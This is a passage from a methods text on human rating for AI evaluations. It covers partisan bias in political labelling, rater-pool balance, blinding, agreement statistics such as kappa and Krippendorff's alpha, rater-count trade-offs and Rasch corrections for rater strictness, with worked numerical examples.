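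Raters were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name. The populist radical right party's name also changed their labels. The study's abstract says raters chose "anti-immigration" less often for that party, but van der Velden and colleagues summarise the study as finding that they chose it more often. The names of the mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no detectable effect. Raters seemed to rely on the names mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Ten raters are too few to show how common this is, but the random assignment makes it clear that the names caused the changes.

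Van der Velden and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in 2023. Participants read statements on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, against, or took no position. The researchers varied two things: whether participants saw the party's name or an "X", and whether the statement was clear or ambiguous. These were the American versions for immigration:

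| | Party named | Party masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. | X say immigration should be made more difficult. |
| Ambiguous | Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders. | X say many immigrants are crossing our borders. |

In their preregistered plan, the researchers counted a statement as taking a position only if it calls for a change and gives the direction of that change. Under this strict definition, the correct label for the ambiguous statement is "no position". The researchers later added a more lenient definition, which accepts some reasonable guesses.

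Ideological distance was the gap between the participant's place on a left-right scale and the party's. On clear statements, most people chose the correct label whatever their politics. The largest estimated effect of distance on correct answers was 0.2 percentage points per unit of distance.

Results for ambiguous statements were mixed. Under the strict definition, Dutch participants far from the party were right about 40% of the time, and those close to it about 30%. Under the lenient definition, distance lowered Americans' accuracy by about 5 points. These effects are small and point in opposite directions, so they provide little evidence that people generally misread parties they dislike.

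Van der Velden and colleagues also expected politically knowledgeable people to read more into ambiguous statements, and they conclude that this happened. Someone who knows the Republican platform can easily take a remark about border crossings as a call for restrictions. But the results of the formal tests varied by country and definition, so this conclusion is less certain than the finding that there was almost no effect on clear statements. Evaluators who recruit raters for their knowledge of politics should still guard against this by including statements in the qualifying test that sound like a party's known position without stating it.

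### What masking can and can't do

Masking the party didn't reduce the effect of ideology in either country. This isn't surprising for clear statements, because ideology had almost no effect to reduce. A statement's content can also reveal the party. Most Americans, for example, could guess which party "X" is if X wants a wealth tax.

In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, masking did help with ambiguous statements. Ambiguity reduced the chance of a correct label by 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name and by 30 points when they didn't. Masking also reduced the share of people who read a position into an ambiguous statement, from 85% to 80%. For statements about immigration, however, masking made people more likely to do so.

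Even without a party's name, four in five people found a position where there was none under the strict definition. Participants had no training or written definition of a position. A rule such as "a call for change without a direction is not a position", with a few examples, might therefore help more than masking, although the experiment didn't test this.

Masking is still worth doing when it takes little work and raters don't need to know the party to apply the rubric. For the web shop, the evaluator would replace the party's name with "Organisation A" and remove its slogans and candidates. If someone who reads a sample can still usually guess the party, the evaluator should look for remaining clues or accept that the masking has failed.

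Sometimes identity is part of what is being tested. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether language models treat countries in a conflict alike. To check the automated graders, two master's students scored pairs of answers, seeing the countries' real names but not the graders' scores. On a representative half of the sample, the students agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.81, a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. That is high, but it can't rule out that both students sympathized with the same countries.

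Evaluators can test for political sympathies by swapping the parties' names, as they can with the names of models. Suppose a model's answer criticises one party's tax plan. Half the raters see the original, and the other half see the same text with the rival party's name. Each half contains equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

| Raters | Call it biased when it criticises the left-wing party | Call it biased when it criticises the right-wing party |
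|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 65% | 35% |
| Right-leaning | 35% | 65% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The name changed each group's ratings by 30 points, but the averages in the bottom row are identical, so an evaluator who looked only at that row would conclude that the name didn't matter. Evaluators therefore need to know their raters' politics. It is safer to ask after the rating is finished, so that the question doesn't remind raters of their loyalties. The text also has to remain plausible after the swap. If the rival party has never proposed such a tax, raters may react to the error rather than to the name.

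### How the panel's politics change the result

If raters' politics affect their labels, the result depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters would call a certain answer biased. The evaluator draws three raters at random from a large pool and takes a majority vote.

If 80% of the pool leans left, and left-leaning raters have a 70% chance of calling the answer biased while other raters have a 40% chance, then the chance *p* that a randomly chosen rater calls it biased is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%. The probability that at least two of three raters call it biased is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 70%. With a balanced pool, *p* is 55% and that probability falls to 57%.

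| Pool | One rater says "biased" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% left-leaning | 64% | 70% | 93% |
| Balanced | 55% | 57% | 69% |
| 80% right-leaning | 46% | 44% | 34% |

The choice of rater pool matters more with a larger panel. A panel of 25 raters from the left-leaning pool almost always labels the answer biased, while a panel of the same size from the right-leaning pool usually doesn't.

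Even with a balanced pool, one in four panels of three will come entirely from one side. An all-left panel has a 78% chance of calling the answer biased, and an all-right panel has a 35% chance. Evaluators can avoid one-sided panels by drawing a fixed number of raters from each side. If they are measuring perceptions, they can also drop the majority vote and report that 70% of raters on the left and 40% of raters on the right found the answer biased.

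Rater pools are often unbalanced. Sap and colleagues screened for a politically diverse group, but 59% of participants in their larger study were liberal and 29% were conservative. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that reference labels often come from a handful of people who study or work at universities.

Webb Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with such differences: adjusting labels for the rater's identity, weighting them to match the target population, and modelling each group's labels separately. Weighting is the simplest. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate the answer, and 56 of the left-leaning raters and 8 of the right-leaning raters call it biased. The raw figure is 64%. Giving each side half the weight produces 55%, the same as a balanced pool would.

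Weighting makes half the result depend on 20 people, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 9 for a panel of 50 from each side. It also assumes that the conservatives in the pool resemble conservatives elsewhere, which may not be true of those who do online rating work.

Balancing raters' politics is a poor remedy when the rubric has a correct answer. If the answer in the example doesn't meet the definition of bias, the balanced pool is wrong 57% of the time, while a panel of three right-leaning raters is wrong only 35% of the time. If the answer does meet the definition, left-leaning raters do better. Opposing errors cancel only if they are about equally large, and an evaluator usually can't tell whether they are. When raters split politically over a factual question, it is better to find out which rule the two sides are reading differently.

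### What 10,007 Americans thought of AI models' answers

In the best-known study of perceived slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, without naming the models. Participants compared answers head to head, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The study gathered 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

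According to Harrison, Republican participants saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democratic participants saw one in the models of seven. Republicans considered the slant stronger. Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

Participants from both parties saw a leftward slant in most companies' models. This agreement is more informative than the overall average, because changing the proportion of Republicans would change the estimated size of the slant but probably not its direction. Hiding the models' names also prevented participants from simply repeating what they had heard about OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI, whose models ranked second for perceived slant.

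The study can't show whether the answers were accurate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics that depend largely on values, and they caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging political answers. Hall told Harrison that people may consider a wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted. Participants also perceived less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. That instruction may improve answers about the death penalty, but it could make a model needlessly vague about an established fact.

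A 2026 Washington Post test came closer to applying a fixed definition. According to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, journalists asked six models more than two dozen questions, requested 30-word answers, and classified each answer as presenting left-wing views, right-wing views or both. The method drew on earlier work at Stanford and Dartmouth.

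The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

OpenAI and Google are again at opposite ends, although the raters, questions and models were all different. This makes it less likely that the public's ranking came from the politics of one panel. The percentages call for more caution, because a 30-word limit encourages a model to drop one side and journalists have to decide which arguments count as left-wing. Repeating the classification with raters of known and varied politics would show how much those decisions affect the percentages.

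### Whether balance assumes that the truth lies in the middle

Balancing a panel between two parties may seem to assume that the truth lies halfway between them. Suppose a model correctly describes a scientific finding that one party's supporters tend to reject. If 50% of them and 10% of the other party's supporters call the answer biased, a balanced panel would give it a bias score of 30%. Training the model to lower that score could make it less accurate.

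Rating scales can contain the same assumption. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives an automated grader a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer and asks it to place a model's answer between them, on a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), with 3 as balanced. The midpoint therefore depends on the samples. If the left-wing sample is mild and the right-wing one extreme, an answer halfway between them is fairly conservative but still counts as balanced. The method does avoid treating vagueness as balance, because a separate score rewards answers that reach a real conclusion.

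One reply is that a balanced panel can measure only whether both sides feel fairly treated, while specialists rate accuracy separately. The model in the example would then score high on accuracy and low on perceived fairness among one party's supporters. Readers could see both scores and decide how much each should count.

Another reply is to require balance only where reasonable people disagree. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one. A model can then state a well-established fact without giving equal space to those who dispute it.

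Someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and that decision may be as political as the ratings. The rubric should therefore list the questions that call for balance, and people with different politics should review the list before the evaluators freeze it. The reviewers won't always agree, but readers will know which questions were listed and can recalculate the result without the disputed ones.

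Hall also warns that neutrality can favour the status quo. An answer that gives equal weight to keeping and changing a law may make the existing law look like the safe choice. He sees no clean solution and advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on. Two-party balance also leaves out people who support neither party, and an American panel can't represent opinion in other countries.

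These objections show that political balance isn't a test of truth, but they don't justify a panel that leans heavily to one side, because its majority is no more likely to be right. Even on factual questions, including raters from both sides helps evaluators notice when politics is affecting the labels.

### Whether professional training protects raters

Evaluators might hope to avoid the problem by hiring professionals who are used to setting their politics aside. Dan Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested this with 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. (Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is not the Kahan who studied blinding in medical trials.)

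In one case, participants decided whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve had broken a law against discarding debris. Some participants read that an aid group had left the water for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and others read that it belonged to workers building a border fence. The law was ambiguous, but who left the containers should have made no difference.

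It made a large difference to the public. The researchers compared people who favour social hierarchy and individualism with people who favour equality and community, because these groups tend to disagree about immigration.

| Members of the public who saw a violation | Aid group | Fence builders |
|---|---|---|
| Favour hierarchy and individualism | 77% | 41% |
| Favour equality and community | 52% | 74% |

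The second case concerned a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, which supported or opposed abortion depending on the version of the case. Across both cases, the identities changed the public's likelihood of finding a violation by 22 percentage points (margin of error ±6) in the direction that matched their values. For judges, the estimate was -5 points (±12), which rules out an effect as large as the public's but not one of up to about 7 points.

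Lawyers resembled the judges, but law students were swayed by their politics almost as much as the public, so some legal education wasn't enough to prevent bias. The judges' training seemed to protect them only when they were interpreting the law. When they rated the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, they split along the same political lines as everyone else.

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, found less encouraging results among economists. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each statement. The participants agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source, or to no one, than when it was attributed to a mainstream source.

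The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Judges applied a legal text using their profession's shared methods, while economists said how much they agreed with a claim. Some economists may also have treated a respected name as evidence that the claim was sound, which isn't necessarily ideological.

For AI evaluations, this suggests that expertise helps most when the rating resembles the expert's normal work. An immunologist's training might keep politics out of ratings of how accurately an answer describes a vaccine's side effects, but probably not out of ratings of how fairly it discusses vaccine mandates. Neither experiment involved rating AI outputs, so evaluators should test their own experts by swapping names, as they would with any other raters. A short training session probably won't give raters the protection that the judges gained over a career.

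### The companies' own tests use automated graders

The political bias tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2025 don't rely on human raters for their scores. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a policy. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. People graded an earlier version of the test by hand, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 now grades it.

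Anthropic reports that its grader agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with another Claude model on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. But graders that agree more often can still share a bias. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses language models to rate political positions in the Middle East, notes that models often have similar political tendencies and may have learned them from overlapping texts. Several models used as graders may therefore all lean the same way.

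Comparing graders from rival companies is still useful, especially when one of them is grading its own developer's models. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. When staff checked by hand, they found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders were using different definitions of even-handedness, which staff could not have learned from the scores alone.

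OpenAI uses GPT-5 thinking to grade answers to about 500 questions for five kinds of bias, including personal political opinions and one-sided coverage. The company checked the grader against reference answers it had written to illustrate its standards, and it mentions no human raters. This check can show that the grader follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but finding out whether conservatives and liberals would both see the reference answers as fair requires asking them.

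Other evidence suggests that a model's reputation for political bias is a poor predictor of how well it grades. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared automated scores for 250 news segments with the average scores of human raters. Three commercial models with different reported leanings, from xAI, OpenAI and Google, matched the human scores about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) between 0.82 and 0.84. But if the human raters had leaned to one side, a model that matched their scores would have had the same lean.

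A grader's political bias matters less when evaluators compare answers that the bias should affect equally. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research centre, describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions with and without the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Graders from Anthropic and OpenAI scored the answers from -3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which was small but statistically significant.

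If a grader places every answer half a point too far to the right, it will score two answers with true values of -0.3 and -0.2 as 0.2 and 0.3. The difference is still 0.1, so the estimated effect of memory is correct. But both answers appear to favour Republicans when they actually favour Democrats. An evaluator who wants to know which party a chatbot favours, rather than what changes its answers, therefore has to check the grader's zero point against people from both sides.

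## Labelling independently and measuring agreement

Agreement between two raters about a transcript is stronger evidence than one rater's label only if they reached their labels separately. If they discussed the label, or something biased them both in the same direction, the second label adds little. Evaluators therefore use independent coding, in which two or more raters label the same items without seeing or discussing each other's labels. The evaluators then measure how closely the labels agree.

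### Keeping raters apart

Raters would label the 400 web-shop transcripts alone, in software that shows them only their own labels. Each would also get the transcripts in a different order, because a borderline case can look mild after five blatant ones, and attention fades late in a session. If everyone followed the same order, these effects would cause errors on the same transcripts, and the shared errors would be counted as agreement.

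Raters with questions about a transcript they are still labelling should ask a coordinator who isn't rating. If they ask each other, the more confident one may decide for both. The coordinator should answer only by pointing to the relevant part of the frozen rubric. If the rubric doesn't settle the question, the rater chooses "unresolved" and the coordinator records the gap.

Raters should also have no stake in the result. This rules out people who built the model or proposed the hypothesis, but pay can create a stake too. A bonus for matching other raters rewards people for guessing what the others will say. Dropping raters because they often disagree with the majority also raises agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

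Evaluators can look for careless work without checking whether raters agree with each other. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 people and removed 19 of them for low-quality work. The signs included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label.

### Why a shared suggestion makes agreement misleading

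Showing raters an automated grader's label and asking them to correct it can bias their labels without saving time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. A language model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's.

The researchers then scored models against the assisted labels. For some labels, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right cases without false alarms, was up to 0.56 higher than when they used labels from unassisted people. A clear rubric might reduce this effect.

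A shared suggestion can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. Suppose two raters each label transcripts "safe" or "unsafe" and are right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of transcripts, and 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

Now suppose both raters see the same suggestion, which is also right 90% of the time. Each rater copies it 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone, as accurately as before. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they now agree on 88% of transcripts, up 6 percentage points. Of the labels they agree on, 4.8% are wrong, about four times the earlier share.

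Raters trained by the same person can agree simply because they learned the same interpretation. Suppose the rubric's author tells two trainees that "good, that should be enough to report" shows an intention to mislead. Both then label the web-shop transcript "deceptive", although the written rubric doesn't support that label. Their agreement doesn't show that the rubric is clear or that the interpretation is correct.

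Evaluators still have to train raters, but they can use separate practice items and write every ruling they give aloud into the rubric before freezing it. They can also give the finished rubric to someone its author hasn't trained. If that person agrees with the trained raters much less than the trained raters agree with one another, the raters probably learned some rules in training that aren't in the rubric.

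### Choosing a measure of agreement

Four statistics cover most rating studies.

| Statistic | Formula | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Items with matching labels ÷ all items | Any set of categories, alongside another statistic |
| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*) | Two raters and unordered categories, with a weighted version for ordered ones |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D* ÷ *C* | Any number of raters, including when some labels are missing, and categories, ordered labels or numerical scores |
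| Intraclass correlation | *V*(items) ÷ [*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error)] | Numerical scores |

In the formula for kappa, *A* is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and *E* is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

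Alpha is based on disagreement. *D* is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item, and *C* is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole study. For unordered categories, any two different labels have a disagreement of 1. For numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference, so scores of 1 and 5 count 16 times as much as scores of 1 and 2. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced work, where raters often label different numbers of items.

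The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into real differences between items, differences in how generous the raters are, and leftover error. Suppose these have variances of 225, 100 and 100. The correlation is the first variance divided by the total, 225 ÷ 425, or 0.53. Some researchers leave out the raters' generosity because they care only about whether raters put items in the same order, which gives 225 ÷ 325, or 0.69. Others report the reliability of the average score from several raters. With four raters, the last two variances are each divided by four, which gives 225 ÷ 275, or 0.82. Because the same scores can produce all three figures, researchers need to state which version they used.

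Researchers also disagree about what counts as good agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, says that medical researchers often want an intraclass correlation above 0.75, and that scores from different statistics aren't always comparable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises reporting more than one measure, because none fully captures the quality of the labels.

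### Why rare harms lower kappa

Suppose two raters label 200 transcripts in each of two evaluations and disagree on 16 each time. Unsafe transcripts are rare in the first evaluation and make up half the total in the second.

| | Unsafe transcripts are rare | Unsafe transcripts are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 12 | 92 |
| Both raters say "safe" | 172 | 92 |
| Only the first rater says "unsafe" | 8 | 8 |
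| Only the second rater says "unsafe" | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |

When unsafe transcripts are rare, each rater labels 10% of transcripts unsafe. By chance, both would label 1% unsafe (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% safe (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. They actually agree on 92%, which is 10 of the 18 points available above chance, so kappa is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. When unsafe transcripts are common, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same results.

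Equally skilled raters can therefore get very different kappas. Suppose each rater catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, with independent errors. If half the transcripts are unsafe, their kappa is 0.72. If 5% are unsafe, it falls to 0.41, although percentage agreement rises from 86% to 90%. An evaluator who measures kappa on a test set with a lot of misconduct shouldn't expect the same figure on ordinary transcripts.

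*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats such low values as a possible artefact of the statistic, and also reports percentage agreement so that readers can recognise these cases. Reporting both is good practice, but a low kappa can also reflect a real problem. In this example, when only 5% of transcripts are unsafe, slightly more than half of each rater's flags are false alarms. Percentage agreement stays high despite these errors because the raters agree on so many obviously safe transcripts.

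*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that three language models used as graders had high percentage agreement but low kappas on one category with very unbalanced labels. The average kappa across all the comparisons was only 0.118.

Some statisticians prefer AC1, an alternative to kappa developed by Kilem Gwet that changes less when one label dominates. AgreeStat Analytics' *Inter-Rater Reliability Repository*, the site of Gwet's software business, promotes AC1 by pointing out that raters can agree 90% of the time and still have a kappa of zero. For example, if one rater flags 20 of 200 transcripts and the other calls all 200 safe, kappa is zero and AC1 is 0.89. For a safety evaluation, kappa is the more useful warning here because the second rater has not identified any harm.

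The simplest solution is to publish the counts and how often, when one rater chose "unsafe", the other did too. In the table, that share is 60% when unsafe transcripts are rare and 92% when they are common. Kappa is also less precise for rare harms. With 200 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.75 when unsafe transcripts are rare and from 0.76 to 0.92 when they are common.

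### High agreement between biased and unbiased labels

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are correct. In the earlier example with 200 transcripts per model, the unblinded rater exaggerated the gap between the models but still matched the blinded labels on 97% of transcripts. Both sets of labels include 100 marked "unsafe", so chance agreement is 62.5% and kappa is 0.92.

The careless raters in that example distorted the comparison less, but their kappa with the blinded labels was only 0.75. A minimum kappa of 0.8 would therefore reject the better set of labels and accept the worse one.

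A shared expectation could make two unblinded raters agree more closely without making their ratings more accurate. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) therefore recommends combining measures of reliability, such as agreement, with measures of validity, which require a trustworthy standard. In safety evaluations, hidden check items can provide that standard if they come from every model and condition. Evaluators can then compare how many mistakes raters make and which model those mistakes favour.

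### More raters or more transcripts

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 labels could have one person rate each of 1,000 transcripts, or ten people rate each of 100. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested such trade-offs in *Forest vs Tree*, using data on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and a slightly worse one with added noise. They then varied the number of items and of ratings per item, and checked whether a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

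*Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty's (2026) summary of the results for Google, reports that the best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on what the test measured. More items usually help more than extra raters when a test measures how often a model matches the majority label. When it measures how well a model reproduces the full range of human opinion, each item needs more raters, often over ten. With a suitable balance, about 1,000 labels in total could be enough.

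Labelling more transcripts makes an estimated failure rate more accurate. With *N* transcripts and *K* raters for each, the estimate's typical error is √[(*V* + *W*/*K*)/*N*], where *V* is the variance between transcripts and *W* the variance between raters of the same transcript. If a fifth of all labels are "unsafe", for example, *V* might be 0.10 and *W* 0.06.

| Transcripts | Raters per transcript | Typical error in the failure rate |
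|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 333 | 3 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 percentage points |

Adding another rater to the same transcript reduces only the variation that comes from raters, while adding another transcript also reduces the variation that comes from transcripts. But an evaluator with one rater per transcript can't measure agreement or notice that a rater has misunderstood the rubric. A reasonable compromise is to give a random sample of transcripts to two or more raters and the rest to one. Reference labels need more raters because each label has to be reliable.

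### When the same few people label everything

The calculation in the table assumes that a different person supplies every label. In practice, a few raters usually label many transcripts each, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Suppose raters' personal rates of calling transcripts "unsafe" vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The typical error is then about 5.2 points if one person labels all 1,000 transcripts, 2.6 if five people share them, and 1.6 if 25 people do, compared with 1.3 if every label comes from a different person.

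A year after *Forest vs Tree*, the same four researchers studied this problem in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026). They ran their simulations in two ways. One tracked which rater gave which labels, and the other drew new raters for every item, as if no rater had labelled more than one item.

Ignoring the raters' identities made the results look too certain. With 5,000 chatbot-safety labels, comparing how often the two models matched the majority gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation ignored identities and 0.045 when it kept them. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. When the researchers made the models more alike, the difference was significant with 25,000 labels when the simulation ignored identities, but was not significant even with 50,000 when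 it kept them.

The problem also affected online comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation treated each batch as the work of one group of people, the same comparison needed 2,500 labels instead of 500.

Pandita and colleagues recommend using more raters per item. For some measures, the best number in the chatbot-safety data was 100, the largest they tried. That figure is a poor guide for an evaluation with a strict rubric, because their datasets recorded people's widely differing opinions about toxicity, safety and offensiveness. They also simulated error as random noise, so extra raters wouldn't necessarily help against a bias that most raters share. The general lesson is to give each rater a permanent code, keep every individual label, and use a statistical test that treats one person's labels as connected.

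When comparing two models, evaluators can cancel much of the effect of differences in strictness between raters by having each rater label transcripts from both models. For the 400 web-shop transcripts, eight raters could work in rotating pairs, with both raters in a pair labelling the same transcripts. Each rater would label 100 transcripts, and each of the 28 possible pairs would have about 14 in common.

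### Separating strict raters from unsafe transcripts

Rotating pairs also make it possible to estimate how strict each rater is. If one rater calls 30% of transcripts unsafe and another calls 15% unsafe, the first may be stricter or may have received worse transcripts. A many-facet Rasch model, developed for exams marked by several people, can tell these explanations apart when raters have labelled some of the same items.

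With yes-or-no labels, the simplest version is ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *h* + *s*. Here *P* is the probability that a rater calls a transcript unsafe, *h* is how unsafe the transcript is, and *s* is how strict the rater is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. If *h* is 0, a rater with an *s* of 1 has a 73% chance of saying "unsafe", and one with an *s* of −1 has a 27% chance. If *h* is 2, the chances are 95% and 73%. A computer finds the values of *h* and *s* that best fit all the labels.

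For scores with several levels, *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the formula ln(*P*ₖ/*P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ. The left side compares the probability of score *k* with that of the score just below it. The right side combines the output's quality (*θ*), how hard it is to score well on the criterion (*δ*), the rater's severity (*ρ*) and how reluctant that rater is to move up to score *k* (*τ*ₖ). The last term identifies raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

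Raters need to label some of the same transcripts, because otherwise no statistical method could tell a strict rater from an unsafe model. Suppose rater A calls 30 of 100 transcripts from a new model unsafe, while rater B calls 18 of 100 from an old model unsafe. Both also label 50 other transcripts, of which A calls 20 unsafe and B calls 10. A's odds of saying "unsafe" are therefore about 2.7 times B's. Applying B's standard to the new model gives a failure rate of roughly 14%, so it may be safer than the old one despite its higher raw rate. Even with 50 shared transcripts, this correction is only approximate.

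Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied their model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored the work of 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of these two had received many of its scores from unusually harsh raters.

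The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. They fitted a separate model for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint model with source as a factor, which makes comparisons between sources less certain. The raw scores had another weakness. Raters gave the top mark so often that they agreed exactly on 68.5% of accuracy scores but had a weighted kappa of only 0.50.

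A correction for strictness also can't remove every bias. The unblinded rater in the earlier example was too lenient on the new model and too harsh on the old one by the same amount, so a basic Rasch model would estimate the same overall strictness for that rater as for the blinded raters. To detect the bias, the evaluator would have to add a term for how strict each rater is with each AI model. Even that term would miss a preference shared by every rater, because the statistical model would treat it as a difference between the transcripts.

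### Individual and group differences in 36,400 safety ratings

DICES, the collection of chatbot ratings by Aroyo and colleagues, suits this kind of analysis because every rater labelled every item. Its smaller set contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall label for the conversation was "unsafe".

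This rule makes the overall label very sensitive to small errors. If a rater had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and these errors were independent, the rater would wrongly call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers of five randomly chosen DICES raters on 100 conversations. The raters' severity spanned 2.49 logits. On a yes-or-no question, if the rater readiest to see harm had a 50% chance of answering "yes" for a conversation, the most reluctant rater would have only an 8% chance. The researchers call the most reluctant rater the "most severe" because the model was designed for examinations, where a severe marker gives low scores. On a harm scale, a low score means the rater found the conversation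 safe, so readers need to check whether "severe" means quick or slow to see harm.

Pairs of these raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time, but each rater was fairly consistent, so they seemed to be applying different standards rather than answering carelessly. The disagreement also depended on the question, with an intraclass correlation of 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for breaches of policy. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, and Niu and colleagues suggest dropping it or defining it more clearly. Evaluators who offer raters an "unresolved" label should check for the same problem.

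After screening, 104 DICES raters remained, with 36,400 overall ratings of the 350 conversations. Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and all other raters, a combined group of Black, Latino and multiracial people, 33.9%. In a Rasch analysis that allowed for differences between individual raters and conversations, the gap between Asian and White raters was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the gap between Asian raters and the combined group was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Age and gender made little difference.

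The significant estimate of 1.05 logits applies to conversations about gender and sexuality, the baseline topic, because the analysis let the gap vary by topic. For health, the estimated gap was only about a third as large. The comparison included only 21 Asian and 25 White raters, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could have affected it. DICES was also designed to record different views of safety, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either group made an error.

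Individuals within a group also differ a great deal. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) correlated each DICES rater's labels with GPT-4's. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender. An evaluator who wants to know how strict a rater is should therefore measure it rather than infer it from the rater's background.

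Simulations based on the 36,400 ratings also estimated how reliability changes with the size of a team.

| Team size | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2% |
| 6 | 65.8% |
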